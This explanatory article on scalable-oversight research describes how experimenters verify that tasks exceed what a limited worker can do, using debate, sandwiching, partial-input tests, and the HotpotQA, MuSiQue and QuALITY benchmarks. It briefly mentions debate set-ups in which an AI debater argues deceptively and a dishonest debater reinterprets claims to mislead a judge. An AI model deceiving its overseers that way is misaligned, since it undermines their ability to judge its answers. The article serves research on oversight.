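# How researchers verify that a test task is too hard for one limited worker

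## What the check is for and what it has to show

Factored cognition is a way of solving a task by splitting it among workers who each see only a little of it. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, the research organisation behind many of the early experiments, explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with fifteen minutes and a computer can look up facts and do calculations, but probably can't answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics. If the person can delegate up to 100 subtasks to equally able copies, who also have fifteen minutes each and run so fast that their answers come back at once, the group can do more than the person alone. Each copy can then be given 100 assistants of its own, and so on, which raises the question of what such a tree of short-lived workers can and cannot do.

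Ought is interested in the question because a machine learning model can learn to imitate people who think in small, explicit steps, and many copies of the model can then do the steps.

A related problem is scalable oversight, which Amodei and colleagues defined in 2016 as making effective use of limited human oversight when training AI models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, shifted the emphasis to supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task needs. One candidate solution is to split a task that people judge badly into subtasks that they can judge well, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Another is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. The evidence for all such methods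 comes from experiments with stand-ins, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using one in production.

An experiment that splits a task among limited workers can succeed because one of them could have done the task alone. Suppose ten people each read a different page of a ten-page story and together correctly answer a question about the plot. If the first page contains the answer, the person who read it could have answered without the others, so the result is no evidence that splitting extends what limited workers can do. Debate experiments have the same weakness, because a judge who sides with the right debater may have known the answer beforehand. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded what their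 judges believed before any debate began.

### Four limits on a worker

A bounded worker is a person or model with a stated limit on time, knowledge, tools or the text they can see.

Bowman and colleagues limited time by giving people five minutes to answer questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a limit on text. A judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters of the review, never all of it. Two experts who had read the whole review offered competing answers, one honest and the other deceptive.

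In the 2019 OpenAI debate experiments described in *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, the judge was limited by knowledge. The questions were short physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. Anyone can read that question in a few seconds, but the judge doesn't understand the concepts well enough. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) limited the judge's tools. They gave a calculator to the models arguing about grade-school mathematics problems and withheld it from the model judging them.

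A task can exceed one of these limits without exceeding another. Most people can't answer the questions about the 5,000-word story in five minutes, but an ordinary college-educated adult can answer them in half an hour, because they need no special knowledge. The ice cube task is hard for lack of knowledge rather than lack of time. A claim that a task is too hard for one worker is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which limit the task exceeds.

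The choice of limit also affects what an experiment finds. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate with language models as both debaters and judges. In some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In others, everyone saw the same material and the judge was a weaker model. Debate beat the judge's unaided answers when the article was hidden, but gave little or no advantage when nothing was hidden. GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, appeared in both forms, once without an article and once with an article that explains the answer. Debate's success when the judge lacks a text is therefore weak evidence that it will help a judge who lacks knowledge or reasoning ability, even when the questions come from the same source.

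In practice the limits are hard to impose one at a time. Ought (2018) found that a limit of 90 seconds per piece of work forced participants to split questions up but also made them frantic, which may have made the problems harder than necessary. Ought came to prefer a cap on characters, for example 400 in and out of each workspace. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) divides five subtasks of working out value-added tax among one, two, three or five AI agents. Each agent gets only the information and tool permissions its own subtasks require, so splitting the work more finely tightens both limits at once. The one-agent version keeps the rest of the system in place, which makes it a better baseline for isolating the effect of dividing the work than a model working outside that system.

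### The conditions a task must meet

Most obviously, bounded workers must fail when they attempt the whole task. Their score with no decomposition, debate or AI help is the unassisted baseline. Barnes and colleagues list this requirement first among the properties of a good debate question. Smart, attentive judges should often get the question wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right.

The right comparison depends on how the worker is limited. When the debaters are stronger models than the judge, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compares debate with the best performance the judge model can reach on its own through prompting. When the debaters merely have text that the judge lacks, it compares debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues explain that a judge working alone is a weak baseline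 in the second case, because a debate gives the judge extracts from the hidden text, and almost any method that passes on information will do better than no information. The unassisted baseline can still show that the task is too hard for the worker, but not that the method is a good one.

The check must also show that people with full access can succeed, meaning people who have the time, text or expertise that the bounded worker lacks. Their score is the full-access reference. Without it, a low baseline is ambiguous, because the bounded worker may have failed only because the question has no answer. Kenton and colleagues measured both scores on their reading tasks by having the same judge model answer once without the article and once with it. The gap between the two scores must also be real. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate gave no benefit in two of the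 model pairings, and in both the critic was not measurably better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without that comparison, an experimenter might have blamed debate for failing to pass on an advantage that the critic did not have.

A low score must then come from the stated limit, and three other causes can produce one.

- Bad questions. While writing arguments for the wrong answer, Barnes and colleagues found that several promising questions were underspecified and left a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped that changing the set-up of a question could often fix this.
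- Low effort. The same team had trouble getting good data from workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, because even screened workers tried to finish as fast as possible.
- Lack of basic skill. Ought ran a programming relay in which each participant worked on a puzzle for ten minutes and passed it on. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles with unlimited time, so Ought had difficulty saying whether the failures came from decomposition at all.

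The most direct way to rule these causes out is to lift the limit for the same people, or for people from the same pool. If scores jump when readers get half an hour instead of five minutes, the questions are sound and the readers are willing and able to answer them. This works well for limits on time, text and tools. But researchers can't give participants doctoral-level knowledge during a study, so tests of a knowledge limit have to compare different people, who may also differ in motivation or general ability.

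The remaining condition is that one worker must be able to do each single step. In Ought's recursive design, a judge could ask follow-up questions, and a new judge would settle each of those in the same way, but a judge at the bottom of the tree had to choose an answer without asking anything further. If the worker can't make that last choice, the whole tree fails. Barnes and colleagues met a version of this problem when they narrowed debates down to one specific claim, a final step that looked small but was still too hard to judge. Debaters had 250 characters to make an argument, which was too little to pin down what a claim meant when it involved unfamiliar physics concepts, so the dishonest debater could reinterpret it at will.

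This condition is hard to meet together with the first one. The task must be hard as a whole but easy in pieces, and experimenters who make the whole harder often make the pieces harder too. If a decomposition fails and nobody has tested the steps separately, researchers can conclude little about factored cognition from the failure.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a test has 100 four-option questions about a long text. Random guessing gives 25%. Bounded workers who attempt the whole task alone score 40%, and people who read the full text score 90%. The headroom is the full-access reference minus the unassisted baseline, here 50 percentage points.

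The raw 40% overstates what the bounded workers know, since some of their correct answers are lucky. Suppose a worker truly knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, with chance *c* of being right. The expected score is

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *c*

and solving for *k* gives the score corrected for guessing:

*k* = (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

| | Raw score | Corrected for guessing |
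|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 0% |
| Bounded worker, whole task alone | 40% | (40 − 25) / 75 = 20% |
| Full reader | 90% | (90 − 25) / 75 ≈ 87% |

The bounded worker knows 20 answers, guesses on the other 80 and gets 20 of those right. Half of its 40 correct answers are therefore lucky guesses, and we cannot tell which from the answers alone. The test meets the first two conditions reasonably well, although a team could answer the 20 known questions correctly without benefiting from splitting the work.

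If a decomposed team scores 65%, it has closed 25 of the 50 points of headroom, so the performance gap recovered (the share of the headroom that a method closes) is one half. Correcting the scores doesn't change this fraction, because the correction multiplies every difference by the same factor.

The raw headroom does depend on the number of options. Kenton and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-option ones by keeping the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. If the invented test were changed in the same way, with knowledge held fixed, the bounded worker's score would rise to 60% and the full reader's to about 93%, shrinking the raw headroom from 50 points to 33. Comparing raw headroom across tests with different numbers of options is therefore misleading.

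The formula also assumes that a person either knows an answer or guesses blindly, which is not true of real workers. On a four-option test, someone who can only rule out two wrong options per question will average 50%, and the correction credits that person with knowing a third of the answers. False beliefs lower the corrected score instead. In a study by Carro and colleagues, human judges chose between one true and one false statement about little-known technologies, and before the debate they were right 41.3% of the time. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the corrected score is about −17%. Nobody can know a negative share of the answers, so the figure reflects either mistaken beliefs or bad luck in the sample. The correction is useful for putting scores on one scale, but it does not measure knowledge exactly.

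Scores near either end of the scale cause a separate problem, because they can hide real differences between conditions. This is called a floor effect when scores are too close to chance or zero, and a ceiling effect when they are too close to the highest attainable score, which in the invented test may be nearer 90% than 100%.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching, an experimental design that builds in most of these conditions. It uses a model whose ability at some task falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts then try to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts.

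Bowman and colleagues, who first tested the proposal in 2022, define three roles. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well but lack some crucial skill or knowledge, so alone they can neither perform it reliably nor check the model's work. The model has most of the needed ability but does not apply it reliably. The experts stay out until the end of each cycle, when they judge how well the non-experts did. One of their examples, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model has learned from a great deal of medical research but also from a great deal of outdated or uninformed writing. People with no clinical training must get only sound advice from it, without asking a clinician or opening a medical textbook.

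In sandwiching, non-experts working alone supply the unassisted baseline described above, and experts supply the full-access reference. If there is no gap between the two groups' results, the experiment is not worth running. An experiment on splitting work among people needs the same two measurements, even when it doesn't include a model. Sandwiching does not by itself guarantee that the questions are sound or that single steps are easy enough.

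Researchers often simplify the design. Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing answer keys, and Kenton and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weaker language models. Both substitutions save money, but the first assumes that the answer key is correct, and the second assumes that a weak model fails in the way a limited person would.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied sandwiching to a decomposition method. Their system breaks the job of specifying a website into a tree of small choices that a non-expert can make by selecting or ranking options. In the main test, on 37 cases, the share of requirements that the finished document met rose from 0.359 with ordinary conversation to 0.554 with their system, for one model. The non-expert was another language model, which the researchers told to act like a layperson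 and gave the intended requirements. Both comparison methods also had an AI system write the document. Because the researchers did not measure what the non-expert could have written alone, the study shows that structured choices beat free conversation but only assumes that the limited worker is weak.

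## Whether the task needs more than the worker can see

Researchers can sometimes show that a task is too hard for one worker without testing anyone. One way is an access argument, which shows that the worker must fail because the answer depends on text the worker can't see. Suppose each page of a ten-page ledger lists one payment, and a worker who can see only nine pages has to give the total. Two ledgers can match on those nine pages and differ on the tenth. The worker can't tell them apart and so gives the same total for both, which must be wrong for at least one.

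The argument works for a sum because every page affects the total, but answers to questions about real documents often don't depend on every page. *XL-DocBench* (2026), a set of questions about very long professional documents, records which pages hold the evidence for each answer. Experts marked several pages for 72.6% of the questions and a single page for the rest, so one worker with the right page could answer more than a quarter of them. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 questions about 800 PDF documents, and 82.7% of the questions need only one step.

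The limit must also cover everything the worker reads during the task, not only what it can see at one time. *AGORA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 362 questions about eight collections of workplace files. Even the smallest collection has 22 million tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any language model can take in at once. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro, searching the files with ordinary computer commands, answered 59.4% of the questions on its own. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) kept models to short contexts, commonly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens, by letting them read selectively and compress their working history frequently. The models lost little or no accuracy on long inputs.

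A model working this way could also count as a chain of short-lived workers who pass notes to each other, which is close to factored cognition. An access argument is therefore safest when the total is capped, as in Ought's experiment with album reviews.

### Lower bounds from complexity theory

A worker who sees the whole text may still be unable to process it. Researchers in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, have produced several proofs of such limits for transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Within each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another.

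*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a theorem about function composition, which means looking something up in one table and then looking up the result in a second. If one table lists everyone's mother and another lists everyone's home town, finding the home town of Ana's mother takes two lookups. Suppose each table has *n* entries, and a single transformer layer has *H* heads, represents each token by *d* numbers and stores each number with *p* bits. The theorem is that the layer cannot solve the problem correctly if

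*H*(*d* + 1)*p* < *n* log *n*

The proof replaces the layer with three people. Grace knows the first table, *g*, and Faye knows the second, *f*. Xavier knows the starting entry *x* and has to work out *f*(*g*(*x*)) from one message from each of them. Faye doesn't know which entry Xavier will need, so her message has to describe her whole table. There are *n*^*n* possible tables, and a message of *B* bits can distinguish only 2^*B* of them. If she sends fewer than *n* log *n* bits, some different tables produce the same message, so Xavier, like the worker with nine pages of the ledger, can't always work out the answer.

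A layer with 32 heads, 4,096 numbers per token and 16 bits per number can carry about 2.1 million bits, so the theorem applies only once the tables have about 124,000 entries. It also covers just one layer, and real models have dozens. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to *L* layers and a longer sequence of lookups. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) restates the result as guaranteeing failure when *Hdp* is no larger than *n* raised to the power 2^(−4*L*). With the sizes above and only two layers, *n* would have to be a number with more than 1,600 digits. No input could be that long, so the same paper treats the bound as a motivating idea.

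Other proofs concern how many steps a model can carry out in sequence. According to a survey, *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a transformer with a fixed number of layers and finite precision that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ or a smaller one. TC⁰ is roughly the set of problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Writing intermediate steps relaxes the limit because the model makes a new pass for each token and reads its earlier output. However, the claim that shallow circuits cannot solve some practical problems is partly an assumption, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) bases on widely believed conjectures.

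Theory and experiment agree closely in at least one case. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) uses word problems of finite groups, which resemble following a ball under a row of cups through a long series of swaps. Small transformers that wrote out their reasoning answered perfectly at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased that reasoning. Models without written reasoning dropped to the predicted ceiling once the input was too long for their depth.

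Researchers can generate such puzzles at random, so a worker has little to remember and no answer is much more likely than another. Most tests don't rule out memory and guessing in this way. A theorem that a layer "cannot solve" function composition means that the layer fails on some tables, but it might still be right about most of them. A test is a fixed list of items, and a worker may be able to guess some, remember others and answer a few from a single sentence, so researchers have to give the worker those items to find out whether it can answer them.

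### The partial-input test

A partial-input test removes part of each item and measures how often a person or model can still answer correctly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure for models. The researcher cuts every training and test example down to a chosen part of the input, trains a new model from scratch and then tests it. With large language models, researchers often skip the training and prompt an existing model with the reduced input.

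Researchers choose what to remove based on the shortcut they suspect. Removing the whole passage shows whether a worker can guess or remember the answer. Leaving one paragraph shows whether one member of a team could have answered alone, which is the most relevant check for factored cognition. If a question has several reasoning steps, or hops, researchers can also hide the result of one step and see whether the worker can still complete the next.

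The resulting score means little unless it is compared with chance and with the score on the full input. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) gives the example of two systems that both score 0.60 with a text. If one scores 0.10 without it and the other 0.50, the text adds 0.50 to the first system's score and only 0.10 to the second's. Xia tests each model with no evidence, with the full text, with passages picked by a search program, and with only the passages that annotators marked as evidence. Xia then calculates the performance gap recovered, using the no-evidence score as the baseline and the marked-evidence score as the reference. That figure isn't meaningful when the marked evidence doesn't raise the score. Xia sorted 200 questions from HotpotQA, a set discussed below, into 38 groups, and for each of three models the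 marked evidence helped in only 28 or 29 of them.

### One paragraph was enough for much of HotpotQA

HotpotQA, released in 2018, became the best-known case of a test that could be solved with less text than its designers intended. Crowd workers wrote its questions to require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In the standard version, each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones, called distractors. The usual score, F1, measures the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one, here from 0 to 100.

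Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately. For each paragraph, the model produced an answer and estimated whether the paragraph contained one. It then took its final answer from the most promising paragraph. The model could not combine facts from two paragraphs, but it scored 67.1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

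One question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo and from another that people used to call it the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, so the reader can answer without using the paragraph about the reserve.

People also did nearly as well without one of the two paragraphs that a question was supposed to require. Min and colleagues gave graduate students 200 "bridge" questions, in which a person, place or thing links the two paragraphs. Students who saw all ten paragraphs scored 87.4. A different group, who saw only the paragraph with the answer and the eight distractors, scored 82.1.

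The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both paragraphs. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as with the bonobo, and 26 contained redundant details. Eight asked for a single fact, and the remaining four had wrong or ambiguous answers. The single-paragraph model did worse on questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first, and was near chance on most of them.

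The test was harder to fix than to diagnose. When Min and colleagues chose distractors that fooled their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8, but retraining it on similar distractors raised the score to 60.1. Most of the drop had come from unfamiliar distractors, and one paragraph was still usually enough. The model also scored only about 38 when it had to search all of Wikipedia, but much of that was because the search missed the right paragraphs. With 500 retrieved paragraphs it scored 39.1, and adding the two intended paragraphs raised this to 53.1.

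In a factored cognition setup, ten readers who each saw one paragraph could have nearly matched the best systems of 2019 by using the most confident reader's answer.

### MuSiQue and the attempt to block shortcuts

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, tried to build questions that a reader can answer only by working through every step. They took single-step questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to the first was a name that appeared in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

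The researchers used partial-input tests to decide which questions to join. Trained models attempted the first question without any text, and the researchers dropped it if the models did well. For the second question, the models had the text but not the linking name, so they might have to work out who succeeded an unnamed person. 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter, compared with 74.5% of the first. Crowd workers then turned the remaining chains into about 25,000 questions of two to four steps, each with 20 paragraphs. The distractor paragraphs held the evidence for other single-step questions, which made them harder to recognise as distractors.

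| F1 score for the answer | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the question only | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Model with the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Model with the question and one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| People with everything | 84.5 | 78.0 |

The models in this comparison had training sets of equal size, and the same crowd workers answered 125 questions from each dataset. The filters helped. Without the filter for disconnected steps, the single-paragraph model would have scored 59.2 on MuSiQue.

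Even so, 32.0 is well above zero, and the best model with access to everything scored only 49.8 on the same questions. Trivedi and colleagues also reran their filter with models trained on the finished dataset, and it would have rejected 21% of the second-step questions that had already passed once. MuSiQue is much better than HotpotQA as a source of tasks for decomposition, but an experimenter would still need to know which of its questions a worker could answer from one paragraph.

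Longer chains of steps can make shortcuts more effective than working through every step. Trivedi and colleagues point out that if a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it completes *k* steps with probability *p*^*k*, assuming the steps are independent. A model that attempts only the last step succeeds with some probability *r*, however long the chain. If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.7, working through every step succeeds more often than the shortcut for three steps (0.73) but less often for four (0.66). In their experiments, a model that worked step by step scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on questions with two, three and four steps. A model that took in everything at once scored around 42 on all three, which is what a shortcut would produce, although other explanations are possible.

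A second version of the dataset uses a more direct defence. It pairs every question with a copy whose paragraphs lack the answer to one of the steps. A model earns credit only if it recognises which copy has enough information and answers that one correctly. A worker who misses the part that differs will treat both copies alike and earn nothing. Under this rule, the single-paragraph model scored 2.3, while the best full-input model scored 34.8.

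### Memorised answers

A worker who already knows the answer doesn't need the text, so Trivedi and colleagues made sure that no single-step question, answer or paragraph appeared in both the training and test data. When they split the data at random instead, the single-paragraph model scored 85.1, and a model that wasn't given the question scored 69.5.

Large language models have the same problem, because their training data probably include the Wikipedia articles behind these questions. On MuSiQue, the question-only model of 2021 scored 4.6. Without the text, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 15.0 in *LongBench* (2023) and GPT-4o-mini scored 21.7 in *Hi-Q* (2026). The corresponding scores on HotpotQA are 19.6, 31.7 and 39.7. The samples and prompts differ, so the trend is only rough. But GPT-4o-mini is a small model that newer ones have long overtaken, and *Hi-Q* reports that stronger models answer a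 larger share of questions from memory. Researchers therefore have to measure the no-text score on the model that will serve as the bounded worker, rather than take it from a paper several years old.

In the same test, a model can answer some questions from memory and others from a single paragraph. *From Crawled to Published* (2025) examines 34 questions that a search-based system answered correctly without retrieving all the intended evidence. The retrieved text contained the answer to 26 of them. The answers to the other eight were not in that text, so the model must have supplied them from memory.

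Several newer benchmarks report how well models score without the documents. On *LongBench v2* (2024), whose questions have four options, most models scored 25% to 30% this way, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They did best on questions about single documents and code repositories, some of which they may have seen in training. On MADQA, six leading models answered 9.1% to 15.2% of the questions correctly from the question alone, averaging 11.2%. The researchers attributed about 3 percentage points of that average to luck on questions with two possible answers and about 8 to memory.

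Models exceed 80% on MADQA when given the documents, more than 70 points above their scores without them, and *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* attributes the difference to genuine comprehension. The comparison shows that the documents are necessary, but not that the questions require more than one page, and most of them don't. No-text scores are therefore a good way to check whether models can answer from memory, but a poor way to check whether a task has to be divided.

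The size of the drop matters as well. *ProfBench* (2025) grades professional work such as financial analysis. Removing the source documents lowered the performance of two OpenAI models by 9.4% to 11.9%. The documents evidently help, but a drop of that size doesn't show that a worker without them would fail.

Some researchers try to remove questions that models can answer from memory. Guo and colleagues gave each candidate question for AGORA to one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without any files and discarded those it could answer. They expect this protection to weaken as later models train on more documents of the same kind. Using invented facts gives longer-lasting protection. In Xia's experiments, three open models answering without evidence scored between 0.24 and 0.30 out of 1 on HotpotQA questions, but less than 0.01 on synthetic ones. However, synthetic questions may be unlike the tasks for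 which anyone would want a team.

### Low scores can hide a shortcut

A partial-input test can reveal a shortcut, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Feng and colleagues made this argument with SNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They added a code word to each sentence so that neither word revealed the label on its own, but the two together always did. A model that sees only one sentence can do no better than chance, while a model that sees both can use the code words to get every item right without understanding either sentence.

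The real dataset contained something similar. Their model scored 70.1% when it saw only the second sentence and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the first, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. Given "The young boy is crying" and the single word "camera", the model correctly chose contradiction, apparently because children in front of cameras tend to be smiling in the training examples.

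In a decomposition experiment that used the code words, a worker who saw only one sentence would fail, so the task does need more than that worker can see. But two workers could solve every item by exchanging a single word. A low partial-input score can therefore show that the answer depends on both parts of the text without showing that they are hard to combine.

A low score may also reflect a weak attempt. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small language model the answer options from MMLU-Pro, a widely used knowledge test, without the questions. With ten options, chance is 10%. The model scored 23% when prompted and 41% after they trained it on the task. They also tested GoldenSwag, a subset of an older benchmark chosen partly to reduce such shortcuts, and their trained model scored 93% without seeing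 the questions. They conclude that any single model gives only a lower limit on how many items can be solved this way. *BenchMarker* (2026) takes a majority vote of three models because individual models' results are noisy.

### High scores and the worker in question

Other researchers have objected that even when a high partial-input score reveals a shortcut, a model that sees the full input may not rely on it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a partial-input model had labelled correctly and edited the context that model hadn't seen so that the right label changed. Models that saw the full input often followed the edited context, even though the shortcut still favoured the original label.

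Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, add that succeeding with only part of the input can take real skill. They gave 12 language models the answer options without the question, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as which number looked "messiest", but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to reconstruct the question. When models tried to reconstruct a science question, their version matched the original 83% of the time if they then answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly.

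Both objections are reasonable when the aim is to judge what a model with the full input is doing, but they are weaker when the aim is to show that a bounded worker needs help. If the worker can answer from one paragraph, it can do the task without help, whether it uses a simple trick or an impressive inference.

It matters whether the tester resembles the worker. Chandak and colleagues' model learned its shortcuts from a large set of answered examples. A person who sees a handful of questions once has no chance to learn such patterns, so the model's 41% doesn't mean that people would do equally well. A person may also do better than a small model, by recognising a story or knowing a fact that wasn't in the model's training data. Min and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people as well as a model. An experiment with human workers needs a partial-input score from similar people who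 work under the same limit and have the same incentive to answer correctly.

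## Testing questions on people who have too little time to read

Unlike a partial-input test, speed validation gives readers access to the whole text, but for too little time to read it. Researchers then record which questions the readers still answer correctly. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) devised the method while building *QuALITY*, a reading test used in several later experiments on debate and AI assistance. They wanted questions that readers could not answer by skimming or searching for keywords. Testing the questions on language models would have been cheaper, but the models of the time did so badly on long texts that the question writers would have learned little from their failures.

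### The construction of QuALITY

QuALITY consists of four-option questions about 381 articles, most of them science fiction stories and the rest magazine journalism and other non-fiction. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each article and wrote ten questions apiece. A writer earned $12.50 per article, plus $1.20 for every clear question that most untimed readers answered as the writer intended and most timed readers missed. On average, 4.2 of the ten questions earned the bonus.

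The readers came from Mechanical Turk. Of 148 people who took a qualifying test on a passage of about 3,000 words, 45 passed, and the researchers invited all 45 to both the timed and the untimed validation. Both groups came from the same pool, so a difference in general ability is unlikely to explain a difference in their scores.

Five people attempted each question in the speed validation. Each reader first studied the question and the four options for as long as they liked, with the article hidden. They then pressed a button to see the article for 40 seconds, and could skim it or search for particular words. After it disappeared, they had five seconds to choose an answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. Readers received $2.25 for a set of ten questions and $0.20 for each correct answer, which came to about $17 an hour.

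Each set included one catch question, which the researchers wrote to be answerable in the time allowed. It might ask who spoke a certain line, which a reader could find by searching for the quotation. Readers got 83.8% of the catch questions right and 48.2% of the real ones. They were evidently trying, and they knew how to search, so low effort probably didn't cause the lower score.

In the untimed validation, readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on an article and its 20 questions, and earned a $0.50 bonus for each answer that matched the majority. Three people answered each question in the training set, and five answered each one in the development and test sets. They also judged whether the question was clear, how much of the article it required and which wrong option was most tempting. The answer key is the majority vote of these readers and the question's writer. Pang and colleagues dropped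 questions that had no majority answer or that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of the 7,620.

A question counts as HARD if more than half of its timed readers got it wrong. There are 3,360 HARD questions, or 49.9% of the total.

Three new readers then answered each of 367 questions without a time limit. Their majority vote matched the key on 93.5% of the questions (89.1% of the HARD ones and 97.0% of the others). These readers had not helped set the key, so 93.5% is an independent measure of accuracy with full access to the text, although a single reader would probably score somewhat lower than a vote of three. The fairest timed comparison is the majority vote of the five timed readers, which was right on 50.1% of the questions, so the headroom is about 43 percentage points.

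### What a reader can cover in 40 seconds

An adult reading silently at a typical speed of about 240 words a minute can read about 160 words in 40 seconds. The average article has 5,159 tokens, counting punctuation marks, or roughly 3,900 words. A timed reader could read about 4% of it, and the whole article would take about 16 minutes. Together, 25 such readers could cover the article if each read a different part.

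Even if the arithmetic shows that nobody could read the whole article in the time allowed, someone might still answer the question by skimming. *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents* (2024) describes skimming as rapid, selective and non-linear, so words per minute is a poor guide to what a skimmer will find. The paper also cites evidence that comprehension falls as reading speeds up, and that skimming is a skill people take time to learn.

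QuALITY's timed readers apparently improved with practice. Their average score rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, even though the writers were getting feedback and bonuses to make their questions harder. The HARD label therefore depended partly on how practised the readers were. Suppose, for illustration, that all questions in a round were equally difficult for everyone. If each reader had a 39.5% chance of answering a question correctly, a majority of five readers would fail on 69% of the questions. If the chance were 58.4%, a majority would fail on only 35%. An experimenter who needs questions that are too hard for practised skimmers should therefore prefer the later batches, which can be identified from the data files that Pang and colleagues published.

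### Whether a hard question needs the whole text

A skimmer may get a question wrong because the answer depends on many parts of the article or on one sentence that is hard to find. A team that reads the whole article will do better than one hurried reader in either case, but in the second case its members have only divided up the search for that sentence.

The untimed readers estimated how much of the article each question required, and their estimates suggest that many HARD questions depend on a small part of it. They judged that HARD questions needed at least a third of the article in 26.1% of cases, compared with 21.7% for other questions. The figures for needing at least a long paragraph or two were 81.3% for HARD questions and 73.9% for the others, so in nearly a fifth of the HARD cases, readers thought a sentence or two was enough. Readers often disagreed, with a median agreement of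 0.12 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This disagreement may hide a wider gap between HARD and other questions, but the ratings don't support assuming that HARD questions require the whole article.

The models' scores also have more than one possible explanation. The best model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3% overall and 38.2% on HARD questions, where guessing would give 25%. The same type of model scored 55.4% when it also had excerpts from the article. Pang and colleagues suggest that this small gain may mean that models were not using the text effectively, which would explain why the score with excerpts was low. The options and general knowledge may also give away part of the answer, which would explain why the model without excerpts scored well above chance.

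The second explanation matters more when choosing tasks for limited workers. The timed readers had the article but scored only about five points higher than a model without it, so they may have answered some questions correctly without any help from skimming. The model had trained on about 90,000 answered questions and the readers had not, so its score is only weak evidence of how well people could do without the text. At least one simple trick fails, since picking the option whose words appear most often in the article gives 26.6%, which is close to chance.

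Pang and colleagues also tested how well models did with nearly ideal excerpts. For each question, they searched the article for sentences similar to the correct answer and gave the model up to 300 words of them, about 8% of an average article. The best score was 78.3% overall and 77.7% on HARD questions. Because people still scored 15 points higher, the researchers concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage. But the 78.3% score could also suggest that 300 well-chosen words are enough to answer more than three-quarters of the questions.

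The figure is weak evidence for either conclusion, because the choice of excerpts can reveal the answer. Sentences picked for their similarity to the correct option will tend to resemble it, so a model can learn to choose the option that looks most like the excerpt. Models trained on QuALITY could learn this, but models trained only on RACE, a large set of school exam questions about short passages, could not. The best RACE-only model scored 59.8%, compared with 53.5% when nobody used the answer to choose the excerpts. This shortcut could also explain why the gap between HARD and other questions nearly disappeared, even though the best models otherwise did clearly worse on HARD questions.

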